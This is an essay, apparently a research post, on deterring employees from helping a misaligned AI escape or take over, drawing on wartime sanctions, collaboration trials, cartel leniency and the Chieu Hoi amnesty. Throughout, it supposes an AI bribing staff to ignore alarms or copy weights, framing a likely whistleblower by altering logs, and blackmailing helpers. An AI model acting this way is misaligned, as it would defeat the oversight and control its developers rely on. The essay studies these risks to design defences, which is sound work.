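Suspending the engineer's access to the company's systems is the fastest response, since monitoring software could do it within seconds of an unusual transfer. It also stops her from giving the AI any more help, so it would be worth doing even if it deterred nobody. But a suspension on full pay isn't much of a penalty unless it leads to dismissal and then to exclusion from the rest of the industry.

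Mistakes would be common. In a company of 2,000 people that includes four helpers, a system that detected 90% of helpers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about four helpers and 20 innocent people. The company could reasonably suspend all 24 for a day while someone checked, but ending 24 careers would be disastrous. Harsher penalties need more evidence, and gathering it takes time that the human side may not have.

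An AI that can alter access logs could exploit this by framing the employee most likely to expose it. Someone the company had wrongly driven out would also be easier for the AI to recruit, since she would have a grievance and no job to lose. Investigators would therefore need records that the AI can't edit, and the suspended employee should be able to respond to the accusation in front of someone who doesn't rely on the AI's account.

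An industry-wide ban would close off other jobs to her, as blacklisting closed off American trade. It would need rules for who goes on the register, and the 1943 rules are a reasonable model. A company that knowingly gave her access to powerful models might face a penalty, but a former colleague who met her for lunch should not. But people who expect AI to take over within a few years, or simply to do their jobs, may not think they would lose much from a ban.

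Cloud companies could also close her accounts. This would matter most for helpers outside the AI company, such as someone who rents servers for an escaped model. Payment records and unusual computing activity might reveal him in time. But computing power is one of the easiest things for an escaped model to replace, because the model may already be running on its own servers. Closing the wrong account could, within hours, stop a small software company from trading, much as the Proclaimed List did to importers in Ecuador. The provider would therefore need someone on call who could restore the account.

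### Freezing her money

Financial sanctions are the modern successors of the wartime blacklists. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Sanctioned by the United States Mexican Individuals and Companies May Have Options* explains that banks may freeze the funds of people the United States lists, close their accounts and reject their transfers, and that many learn of the listing only when a payment fails. Sanctions would suit a fast contest, because the authorities could act before an engineer helping the AI had time to move her money. But US sanctions are designed mainly for foreign threats, so freezing an American engineer's account would probably require a court order or a new law.

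Freezing a helper's bank account can penalise her and block a bribe at the same time. If the AI had already paid an advance into the account, she would lose access to that too. The AI could try to compensate her with cryptocurrency, cash from another helper or goods bought in someone else's name. A weak AI would find this difficult, and she might be unable to pay her rent in the meantime. If the AI had already stolen a fortune, the freeze would mostly be an inconvenience.

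An error would hurt more than one person, because families share accounts. A court could release enough money for food, rent and medicine, but that would also make the penalty milder for the guilty. Snell & Wilmer note that people can ask the authorities or the courts to correct inaccurate information and remove them from sanctions lists. That is an improvement on 1941, but a small business may still be unable to pay its staff while it waits for a correction. Any forfeited money should also go to someone who had no part in the accusation, so that nobody has Ecuador's reason to keep it.

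### A deposit she could lose

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed another kind of penalty to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. A new recruit would pay a deposit roughly equal to the bribes he would be tempted to take. He would receive the income from the deposit each year and get it back when he retired, but he would lose it if his employer dismissed him for corruption.

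The deposit has to be larger if corruption is harder to detect. For a bribe of 100 and a one in four chance of detection, it must be 300 if someone who is caught also loses the bribe, or 400 if they keep it. The larger figure applies to an engineer whom an AI would reward after winning, because dismissing her wouldn't prevent the AI from paying her later.

AI companies could create something like this without asking staff for cash, since many already pay staff partly in shares spread over several years. They could state explicitly that an employee who helps a model escape loses any shares she hasn't yet received. The company would depend on the same logs to detect her help as it would to dismiss her, but once a decision was made, the company or a trustee could cancel the shares in minutes.

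The deterrent effect of such a deposit still depends on who wins. If she stays loyal and the AI wins, her shares will probably be worthless and nobody may be left to return her money. Helping the AI therefore costs her the deposit only if humans win. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, a deposit of 80 gives her an expected loss of only 8, and it would take a deposit of 800 to reach the 80 needed to deter her. Returning the deposit in monthly instalments would give her something to lose in the near future, but each instalment would be small compared with a billion dollars.

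A deposit is more useful against a weak AI. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning, a potential helper expects humans to win and return her money, so a deposit of 80 counts as 72 if she is certain that they would catch her. A deposit could also discourage people from ignoring an alarm for a modest bribe, which is closer in size to a normal salary.

Employers might falsely accuse staff to keep their deposits. To prevent this, an independent trustee could hold the deposits and pay any that were forfeited to a charity neither side had chosen. Employees would need a right of appeal, and the trustee should keep the shares or cash intact until the appeal was over, so that an innocent employee would get everything back.

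## How can threats about the future be made binding now?

If an independent trustee holds the engineer's deposit, her employer can't relent later and give the money back. This arrangement is a commitment device, which makes a threat hard to go back on and so gives people more reason to believe it. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain power over an opponent by giving up their own freedom to choose.

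His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than that, and he loses $5,000 if he does. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A threat of punishment can work in the same way. The person making it may not want to carry it out, but he still gains by binding himself to it, because he never has to carry out a threat that works. Schelling suggests that he stake his reputation on the threat, sign a contract, or hand the decision to an agent who would suffer for backing down. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect for future accidents.

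Some of these devices are very simple. Police officers carried numbered traffic tickets they couldn't erase, so once an officer had written down a car's number, the driver gained nothing by threatening him. Likewise, the AI would have no reason to bribe the engineer to ignore an alarm she can't silence. Schelling also notes that assigning watchmen in random pairs makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats. An AI company could do this with the staff who can open a model's weights.

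But commitments can fail. The seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet, although this would be harder if the buyer had made the same bet with many people. The target also has to know about the commitment. And the target can escape a threat by acting before anyone makes it.

A binding threat makes the engineer's punishment more certain if humans win, which raises her break-even odds. But she would still multiply the penalty by the chance that humans win. Making the threat depend less on a human victory requires different devices.

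### Decrees from exile

In the Second World War, the Belgian, Dutch and Norwegian governments in exile in London could write the laws that their courts would apply after the liberation, even though they couldn't yet arrest anyone at home.

Belgium's government issued its main decree on collaboration on 17 December 1942. Prosecutors in cases of political collaboration or informing had previously had to prove that the accused meant to help the enemy, but now they only had to prove that the accused had acted knowingly. The decree also extended the death penalty to political collaboration. These changes applied only to later acts, so someone who stopped at once could avoid them. But the government also announced that driving, labouring or standing guard for the German army counted as bearing arms, and it applied this to earlier conduct, saying it was only interpreting an existing law.

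In *Onverwerkt verleden*, Dhondt and Huyse (1991) think the justice minister, Antoine Delfosse, probably pressed for harsher laws to deter collaborators. They also say he may have wanted to clear his own name, since his conduct in 1940 had aroused suspicion. In April 1942 an official commission had considered existing law almost sufficient. One minister later reportedly said the cabinet had planned to arrest at most about 1,500 people. The authorities eventually opened more than 400,000 files.

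The decree bound the courts too tightly because death was the only penalty it provided for military, economic and political collaboration. Prosecutors could either follow the law, which led to very severe sentences for minor figures even when judges allowed for mitigating circumstances, or drop the case. For informers, the law allowed anything from five years in prison to death, depending on what happened to the victim. Their sentences were generally milder than those for bearing arms, although many people found informing more hateful.

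By the last year of the war, the ministers expected to have little authority when they got home and saw nothing to gain from softening the law. They kept to the threat to protect their reputations, as Schelling's account would predict, but the threat was badly designed. Politicians recognised the mistake only in early 1946. A law against helping an AI take over could avoid this mistake by making prosecution hard to cancel while leaving judges a range of sentences.

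In December 1943 the Dutch government enacted its decrees, which restored the death penalty for war-related crimes and created new offences, such as exposing someone to arrest or deportation. But it didn't officially announce them until 16 August 1944, when a minister promised on the radio that justice would be "swift, severe and righteous" (Meiboom 2016, *Bijzonder bestraft*). The liberation of the southern Netherlands began the following month. Some news of the plan got out in other ways, and that summer Time's *The Netherlands* told American readers about the death penalty. Even so, the decrees could have deterred few people in the eight months before the official announcement.

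Deterrence may not have been their main purpose. According to Oorlogsbronnen, a Dutch portal for wartime archives, the government feared that people would take their own revenge on collaborators. The Norwegian exiles had the same fear. Paul Hartmann, one of their ministers, argued in October 1941 that the public would realise the prisons couldn't hold every collaborator, and would trust the authorities only if they announced another penalty that could apply to them all. Seemann reports that the exiles often mentioned this penalty, the loss of civil rights, in their wartime messages to Norway.

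Norway offers a rough test of whether collaborators responded to such threats. On 22 January 1942 the exiled government made membership of the fascist party a crime, with a mandatory loss of rights. But the party's membership, including its youth wing, peaked more than 19 months later, on 1 September 1943, according to Statistisk Sentralbyrå. Its growth was already slowing before the decree, so the decree may have deterred some recruits without having a large effect.

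The engineer's formula would predict a small effect. In early 1942 Germany controlled most of Europe, and a Norwegian who expected it to win had little reason to fear a decree from London.

### A warning from the likely winners

The Allies were in a much stronger position on 1 November 1943, when Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin issued the Moscow Declaration on atrocities. They promised to send perpetrators back to the places where they had committed their crimes, where the people they had wronged would judge them. The Allies would decide jointly what to do with major criminals whose crimes had no single location.

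The promise to send perpetrators back, in CVCE's *Moscow Declaration on atrocities* (1943), resembles Schelling's device of handing the decision to an agent. A Polish court would have its own reasons to punish a man who had murdered Poles, even if American officials had lost interest by then. The declaration also warned people who had not yet killed anyone, and so still had something to lose by taking part, to "beware lest they join the ranks of the guilty".

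Churchill had told Roosevelt and Stalin beforehand that he expected such a warning to make some people reluctant to join in massacres, now that they knew Germany would lose. But within nine months of the Declaration, Hungarian officials had helped deport about 437,000 Jews. The Declaration may have made some individuals hold back, which would be almost impossible to detect, but it clearly did not deter enough of them to stop the deportations.

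### The execution of Pierre Pucheu

In March 1944 the French authorities in Algiers went further than a warning. Pierre Pucheu had been interior minister in 1941–42 in the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany. In 1943 he came to French North Africa with the permission of General Henri Giraud, and the authorities there arrested him. A military court tried him for treason while Germany still occupied France. His accusers produced repressive measures that he had signed, and the court apparently heard its most damaging evidence in secret, to protect people in France. Giraud asked the judges to wait until the country was free, Time's *France* reports, but they deliberated for an hour and sentenced Pucheu to death. General de Gaulle, whom Vichy had itself condemned to death, refused to spare him. A firing squad shot him on the ninth day after the sentence, according to Time's *La Comédie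 Est Finie!*

Pucheu's penalty was carried out without waiting for an Allied victory, which gave other collaborators evidence of what the same people would do after one. Suppose a Vichy official had thought it equally likely that de Gaulle's side was serious and would execute 90% of men like him, or that it was bluffing and would execute 10%. He would have expected a 50% chance of execution if the Allies won and caught him. Seeing Pucheu executed should have made him 90% confident that they were serious, raising his chance of execution in that case to 82%. If he gave the Allies an 80% chance of winning, his overall risk would rise from 40% to about 66%. If he gave them only a 10% chance, it would rise from 5% to about 8%.

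In a secret Resistance poll in occupied France, dated 18 May 1944, 60% of respondents approved of the execution. According to the pollsters' report, *Le procès Pucheu* (1944), approval was 91% among resistance members but 44% among civil servants, whom the pollsters described as more or less directly threatened. Many opponents thought the trial should have waited until after the war or taken place in France, where the evidence and witnesses were.

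Some respondents with a record of collaboration said that the execution would discourage others like Pucheu from changing sides, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. The poll's organisers also put its uncertainty at about 10%, and Grémy (2009) explains in *Les sondages d'opinion clandestins dans la France occupée* that people were wary of strangers who asked about their politics. The poll shows that civil servants disliked the execution more than most people did, which suggests that they noticed the threat, but not that any of them stopped collaborating.

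### Does the International Criminal Court deter atrocities?

The International Criminal Court in The Hague has been able to prosecute war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide since 2002. In principle it can charge people even if their side has won at home, so its threat of prosecution depends less on who wins the war.

In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons compared deliberate killings of civilians in countries that had experienced civil wars since the end of the Cold War. They found that governments that had joined the court tended to kill fewer civilians, and that its investigations and prosecutions were also associated with restraint. The results for rebels were more mixed, but the evidence of an effect was better for groups that wanted to be seen as legitimate. However, governments that already intended to behave well may have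 been more willing to join, and statistical controls can't fully correct for this.

Courtney Hillebrecht found that the court's involvement in Libya in 2011 reduced violence against civilians, which also suggests some deterrence. But Alyssa Prorok found that its involvement can prolong civil wars, because leaders who expect a trial have a reason to keep fighting.

The International Criminal Court has no police force and relies on governments to make arrests. In 2009 it issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who stayed in power for another ten years and visited several countries that didn't arrest him. An engineer without an army would be much easier to arrest. But rulers and rebels seem to be restrained partly by wanting foreign governments to regard them as legitimate, and she may not care about that.

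### If the AI wins only in some places

No legal commitment, however firm, can hold after a complete AI victory. If no human authority remains, nobody can enforce a sentence, honour a treaty or pay money out of a trust.

If the AI takes over only some countries, the surviving states could still punish people who helped it. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of taking over the engineer's country but only a 40% chance of taking over everywhere, and that it would reward her if it took over her country. If only her own government would punish her, the punishment could be carried out in just 20% of outcomes, so the deferred penalty would have to be 400 to cancel a reward of 100. If every surviving state would punish her equally, it could be carried out in 60% of outcomes, and a penalty of about 133 would be enough.

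That is the best case, because the AI might protect her inside the territory it controlled. Foreign courts could then do little more than convict her in her absence, take what she owned abroad and make it dangerous for her to travel. If these measures were only a quarter as bad as the full penalty, the penalty needed would be 267.

A commitment by many states to punish people who help an AI take over would be harder to undo than a commitment by one. If one government pardoned a helper in exchange for her expertise, she would still have to fear the others. But any state could gain by sheltering her, especially if the AI offered it something in return.

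The Allies used a joint threat of this kind against people who bought stolen property. On 5 January 1943, seventeen governments and the French National Committee warned people, particularly those in neutral countries, that they might declare invalid any transfer of property in occupied territory, even if it looked legal and voluntary.

A threat to cancel sales after the war can reduce what a thief earns during it. Suppose a looted painting is worth 100 to a Swiss dealer. He thinks the Allies have a 70% chance of winning, and that if they win they will return it to its owner without compensating him. He should pay no more than 30 for it. But the Allies had only reserved the right to cancel such sales, so buyers could hope they wouldn't. In December 1945 Switzerland created a special procedure for owners to reclaim looted property, but owners had only about two years to apply.

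Governments could announce now that they will recover anything a misaligned AI gives to a helper, even from people who later buy it from the helper. A bank or a car dealer would then have a reason to refuse the engineer's money, and an advance would be worth less to her on the day she received it. The rule should spare buyers who had no reason to be suspicious. It would deter buyers less as an AI victory became more likely, because a buyer who was 90% sure the AI would win would still pay up to 90 for something worth 100.

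### Paying people who report an offer

Humans can reward loyalty immediately, while their banks still work. If an employee can get money for refusing an AI's offer and reporting it, she gives up that money by helping the AI, so the reward deters her as much as an immediate penalty of the same size. Unlike a penalty, the reward doesn't depend on investigators catching her in time.

Such rewards would also make recruitment riskier for the AI. If it approaches five people and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If the reward raises each person's chance of reporting to 30%, that figure rises to 83%. If the AI decided that making offers was too risky, the human side would pay very little in rewards.

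Some people would try to cheat. An employee could coax a model into offering her a bribe and then claim the reward. Investigators would need a record of the whole conversation that neither she nor the model could alter. They could also refuse to pay anyone who had brought up bribes first.

A company could also send its staff fake offers as a test. If employees knew that nine in ten offers were tests, an AI's promise would be worth at most a tenth as much to them, and anyone who accepted a test offer could lose her job the same day. But the AI might prove that its offer was real by paying some of the money in advance. Staff might also resent the company's secret attempts to corrupt them, and the company may lose some of the loyalty it needs.

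Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation and don't pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which can include a model escaping its developer's control. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer may not qualify. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the European Union, whistleblower protection extends to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, but a model's attempt to bribe someone is not necessarily a breach by the company.

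The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. This formula would work badly for reports of an AI's offer, because the company may not have broken any law, so there may be no fine to share. A fixed payment within days, from a fund the company can't control, would suit the engineer better.

### Limiting what an AI can pay

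Keeping money away from misaligned AIs would make it harder for them to pay helpers in advance. If the engineer would gain 100 by helping an AI that wins and lose 100 by helping one that loses, an advance worth 80 will persuade her to help if she thinks the AI has more than a 10% chance of winning. With an advance of 30, she will help only if she thinks the chance is above 35%, and with no advance, only if she thinks it is above 50%.

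Governments could require a named person to be responsible for every account that an AI uses. They could also limit how much an agent can send to a new recipient in a day, and delay larger payments so that someone has time to check them. Computing power should count as an asset too, since an AI could sell it or use it to earn money.

These limits would hinder honest commerce. A company whose agent buys parts from hundreds of suppliers may need to pay a new one quickly, and could press for exemptions that a misaligned agent would then exploit. The limits also wouldn't stop an AI from rewarding a helper with favours instead of money. But they would let trustees hold rewards for AIs that cooperate with humans.

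### Threats that change the odds

The way humans make or carry out a threat can also change the engineer's estimate of who will win. Suppose she first gives the AI a 50% chance of winning. She thinks she would have an 80% chance of seeing humans catch a helper quickly if they were going to win, but only a 40% chance if they were going to lose. If she sees such an arrest, her estimate of the AI's chances should fall to one in three. The deferred penalty needed to cancel a gain of 100 then falls from 100 to 50.

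A desperate threat would do the opposite. Suppose the government suddenly announces the death penalty for helping an AI, and she thinks 60% of losing governments would do this but only 20% of winning ones. Her estimate of the chance that the government is losing should rise to 75%. The penalty needed then rises to 300, so the announcement would have to triple the threatened penalty just to make up for the alarm it caused.

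A law that parliament passes before any crisis avoids most of this problem, because nobody can mistake it for a reaction to a crisis. During a crisis, a threat is more convincing if it comes with evidence that the side making it is winning. The Moscow Declaration mentioned Soviet territory that was "being swept clear of the enemy", which readers could check against the war news.

An arrest at an AI company would show the engineer that humans still controlled the logs and the police, but also that the AI had found someone willing to help. The company could reassure her by explaining how it had caught the helper, but if it gave too much detail, the AI would learn how to avoid being caught the same way.

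## Should people who have already helped the AI be offered a way back?

The arrest of a helper may frighten employees who have done nothing wrong out of helping the AI, but it can push someone who has already done the AI a small favour to help it more. If that favour carries the same punishment as copying the weights, he faces no extra punishment for copying them too, and he now needs the AI to win.

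In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) pointed out that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, the attacker has no legal reason to stop short of murder. These penalties lack what economists call marginal deterrence, the extra punishment a person risks by committing a worse crime.

### When every penalty is the maximum

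Suppose an AI offers an employee a deferred reward of 20 for ignoring an alarm and another 80 for copying the weights. The harshest penalty humans can impose is worth −150 to him, and he is sure that if humans win, they will discover whatever he did. He thinks each side is equally likely to win.

| | 150 for any help | 30 for the alarm, 150 for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the alarm | 10 − 75 = −65 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
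| Then copying the weights | 40 − 0 = +40 | 40 − 60 = −20 |

The maximum penalty should stop him from ignoring the alarm. But he might ignore it anyway, because he misjudged the odds for a day or gave in to blackmail. After that, copying the weights is worthwhile to him however poor the AI's chances are. With graded penalties, he would go on to copy the weights only if he gave the AI more than a 60% chance of winning.

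The maximum penalty also gives him a large stake in an AI victory. After ignoring one alarm, he is 170 better off if the AI wins than if humans win, so raising its chances by ten percentage points is worth 17 to him. Under the graded penalties, the same increase is worth only 5.

However, grading the penalty can weaken deterrence. Someone who can ignore alarms but has no access to the weights would refuse to help under the maximum penalty unless he thought the AI had more than an 88% chance of winning. Under the graded penalty, that threshold falls to 60%.

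A uniform penalty still does something to deter further offences if the first might go unnoticed because, as Stigler notes, each one makes capture more likely. If the risk is 30% each time, someone who offends twice has a 51% chance of being caught. This has little effect if the helper thinks investigators already know about the first offence, or if the AI is threatening to tell them.

*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) uses a mathematical model to conclude that the law should leave some very minor harmful acts unpunished. An AI company might likewise choose not to punish an employee who answers a model's suspicious question and reports it that evening.

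Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offense can't influence someone who has already copied the AI's weights, because she faces the highest one. She needs something to gain by turning back.

### Letting the first to confess go free

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices, because the people who know most about a cartel are guilty themselves. In August 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity almost automatic for the first company in a cartel to confess and cooperate. A company can qualify even after an investigation has begun, as long as the department doesn't already know about its part. Its executives can also avoid prison. Only one company per cartel can get this deal, so each has a reason to confess before the others.

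Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the reform's effects using every cartel indictment and similar formal charge the department issued over twenty years. The results were consistent with leniency both exposing more cartels and discouraging new ones. After such reforms, the number of cartels that authorities discover usually jumps and then gradually declines. The jump suggests that existing members are confessing, and the decline suggests that fewer companies are forming cartels.

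The decline could also mean that cartels have got better at hiding, since nobody can count the secret ones. Among more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, the stronger policy had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up, though there were some signs that fewer formed. By 2019 specialists were debating an apparent fall in leniency applications, according to the CPI Chronicle (2019), a competition law journal.

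Many companies also confess late. By one estimate, 80–90% of US applications arrived after the department had opened an investigation. In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Sokol reports that Jun Zhou and Dennis Gartner studied European cases and found that companies often applied long after their cartel had collapsed. If the engineer behaved like these companies, she would confess when she thought investigators were close, which might be after the AI had finished using her.

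### Open arms in Vietnam

In 1963 South Vietnam, with American and British encouragement, began offering amnesty to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents it was fighting. The programme was called Chieu Hoi, usually translated as "Open Arms". Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, reports that defectors spent 45 to 60 days at a reception centre, where their families could join them. Officials questioned the defectors, gave them political lectures and offered them job training. Defectors also got food, clothing, a little money and a six-month draft deferment.

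More than 194,000 people had accepted the offer by early 1972. The cost per person was $14 in 1963 and about $350 in 1969. Some 10,900 fighters came over in the Mekong Delta in 1970. One analyst estimated that the government and its allies would have lost about 1,400 lives removing them by other means, assuming they would all have kept fighting.

Many of the defectors were probably never fighters. In 1964 American advisers thought that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine, and a later estimate for 1969–70 put the share below 22%. The rest included refugees, people who wanted a few weeks' rest and people who wanted money. The government made this worse by paying anyone who persuaded an insurgent to defect. Staff at the centres offered to pose as the persuader and split the reward with new arrivals, and officials ended the scheme in 1969. Spies seem to have been a smaller problem.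 During the Tet Offensive, the communists' nationwide attack in early 1968, no defector was recorded as going back to them, and many fought to defend the centres.

The yearly totals rose and fell with the government's fortunes, though not always.

| Year | People who came over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | Strong start, then a coup against President Diem |
| 1964 | 5,417 | Political chaos and Viet Cong victories |
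| 1965 | 11,123 | American combat troops arrive |
| 1966 | 20,242 | Growing military pressure on the Viet Cong |
| 1967 | 27,178 | Growing military pressure on the Viet Cong |
| 1968 | 18,171 | Tet Offensive |
| 1969 | 47,023 | Government expands its control of the countryside |
| 1970 | about 32,600 | Viet Cong recruitment falls |
| 1971 | about 20,300 | Uncertainty before a presidential election |

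In the first quarter of 1968, around the Tet Offensive, 2,541 people defected, compared with 10,603 a year earlier. The engineer's formula would predict this drop if the offensive made a communist victory look more likely. But the offensive also made defecting more dangerous, and people could surrender most easily where government soldiers had just arrived. The decline in defections after 1969 fits the formula poorly, because the government still looked fairly strong. It may have happened because there were fewer insurgents left to recruit.

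Interviews from 1966 help separate these explanations. Many defectors still expected the Viet Cong to win, but had left because they were hungry, exhausted, afraid of dying or worried about their families. The government could relieve some of that at once. Chaput (2000) reports in *The Chieu Hoi Program and Perceptions of Reality* that the program's propaganda shifted around 1967 from themes such as family and ancestor worship to money and other tangible rewards. Chaput thinks it almost impossible to measure whether the propaganda worked.

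The programme attracted few senior communists. From 1967 it promised defectors careers that matched their experience, but many South Vietnamese officials didn't want to give good jobs to former enemies. By the end of 1971, no former Viet Cong officer had volunteered for the examination to become an officer in the government's army. In 1975 the communists won the war, and the government that had issued the pardons ceased to exist.

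### What is a pardon worth while the AI might still win?

A pardon is also a deferred promise. It can't help the engineer if the AI wins, because there will be no human court to protect her from. Under her original numbers, if she has already copied the weights and keeps quiet, she gets 80 if the AI wins and an expected penalty of 90 if humans win. If she confesses in return for a completely reliable pardon, she gets −20 if the AI wins, assuming it treats her like any other loyalist, and 0 if humans win.

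She should confess only if she gives the AI less than about a 47% chance of winning. At 90%, the pardon is worth 9 to her, and she expects to lose 90 by turning against the AI. Humans would have to add 81 in immediate benefits, such as money, a safe place for her family and protection from blackmail. These might be worth more to her than to someone who has never helped the AI, because she may already be frightened of it.

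She also has to trust the pardon. If she keeps quiet and humans win, she still has a 70% chance of escaping prison. If she confesses and the authorities break their promise, she suffers the whole penalty of 300. So even if she were certain that humans would win, she should confess only if she thought the pardon had more than a 70% chance of holding. If she puts that chance at 80%, she should confess only if she gives the AI less than about a 23% chance of winning.

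The authorities could deal with this by giving her lawyer a signed immunity agreement before she reveals anything that identifies her. They would also have to pay what they promised. Chieu Hoi offered rewards for weapons, but some allied soldiers kept the weapons as trophies and refused to write the receipts that defectors needed to claim the money.

Defectors need protection because the side they leave may retaliate. The Viet Cong treated defection as a crime punishable by death. In late 1968, near Can Tho, they killed the whole family of a defector who had guided allied troops. If a helper confessed, an AI might punish her by publishing her messages or emptying her bank account. She would therefore need a way to confess that the AI couldn't monitor, such as visiting a lawyer without her phone.

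### Help now, repent later

If people expect pardons, they may be more willing to help the AI in the first place. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which leniency does not discourage sufficiently patient companies from colluding and may even increase collusion.

The engineer could treat a pardon as insurance. Suppose the reward if the AI wins and the penalty if humans win are both 100, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning. Without pardons, helping is worth 30 − 70 = −40, so she refuses. If she could wait until the winner is clear and claim a full pardon after a human victory, helping would be worth +30, because she could still collect the reward but would never face the penalty.

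One answer is to pardon the crime without restoring everything she had. In this example, she would refuse to help if she knew she would still lose at least 43 after a pardon. Keeping her out of prison but ending her career in AI might be enough.

With a deadline, a smaller loss is enough to deter her. If there is only a 50% chance that the winner will be clear before the deadline, then half the time she would have to confess without knowing who would win, and a loss of about 18 would deter her. The deadline has to be short. The sixty days the British allowed in New Jersey were long enough for the apparent winner to change. For an employee, the period could start with her first act of help and last a few days.

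An amnesty that nobody expected can't have encouraged people to help the AI before it was announced. But people who have seen one amnesty, even one granted after a victory, may expect another.

Pardoning only the first person to confess also makes confessing a less reliable way to escape punishment. If four helpers are equally likely to be first, each has a 25% chance of a pardon. Even if they could all wait until the winner was clear, helping would be worth 30 − 0.7 × 75 = −22.5. However, the AI could tell each helper that she was the only one, and a helper who believed it would expect to be first whenever she confessed.

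The authorities should also make a pardon depend on what she tells them. She would have to disclose what the AI asked for, what it promised, who else it mentioned and where it sent the weights, and hand over any payment. This information could be more valuable than punishing her. In April 1968 a defector, Tran Van Dac, revealed the Viet Cong's plans for their next offensive. An American who ran the Chieu Hoi programme thought his information alone justified the programme's cost for the year.

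The pardon should cover only what the helper discloses. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that companies may have an incentive to form a minor "sacrificial" cartel and confess to it to protect a more valuable one. The helper might similarly admit to ignoring an alarm so that nobody asks about the upload, and the AI could tell her what to confess.

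### Secret helpers and open supporters

For secret helpers inside a company, the cartel model is the better starting point, because there may be only a handful of them and one confession could expose the whole scheme. If there are four, and each has a 10% chance of confessing each day, a helper who waits a day has a 27% chance of losing her place to one of the other three. The company should tell all its staff about this offer in advance, since an AI that has already recruited some of them might intercept a later announcement, much as the Viet Cong collected and burned the leaflets that advertised Chieu Hoi.

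If only the first confession counted, the other three helpers would have no way back once one had come forward, which is the same problem the maximum penalty creates. Later confessions should therefore earn shorter sentences if they add something new. Someone whom the AI blackmailed into helping might deserve the most generous terms, and might also be the easiest to win back. In a sample of Viet Cong defectors, those forced to join had typically served 7.5 months before leaving, compared with three years for volunteers.

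A helper who repents should receive less than someone who refuses the AI's offer and reports it. Otherwise an employee could gain by helping a little and then confessing for the reward. Anyone who confesses should also lose access to the company's systems immediately, in case the repentance is false.

Open supporters might guard an AI's data centres or run a region on its behalf. They have no secret information to offer, and persuading one of them to leave would achieve little. An offer like Chieu Hoi suits them better. It would give lenient terms to everyone who stops helping by a local deadline, and provide safe places to go, with work or money on arrival. The leniency should not cover killings or other serious violence. The offer should be publicised most where human forces have just regained control and can protect the people who accept.

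Committed leaders would be harder to attract, but they may have grievances that make them open to an offer. Le Xuan Chuyen, a lieutenant colonel, was one of the most senior Viet Cong officers to defect. He told interviewers that people under communism lacked freedom. He also said his superiors had never given him a unit to command in the South and had promoted men he thought didn't deserve their rank. The programme later put him in charge of its national centre in Saigon.
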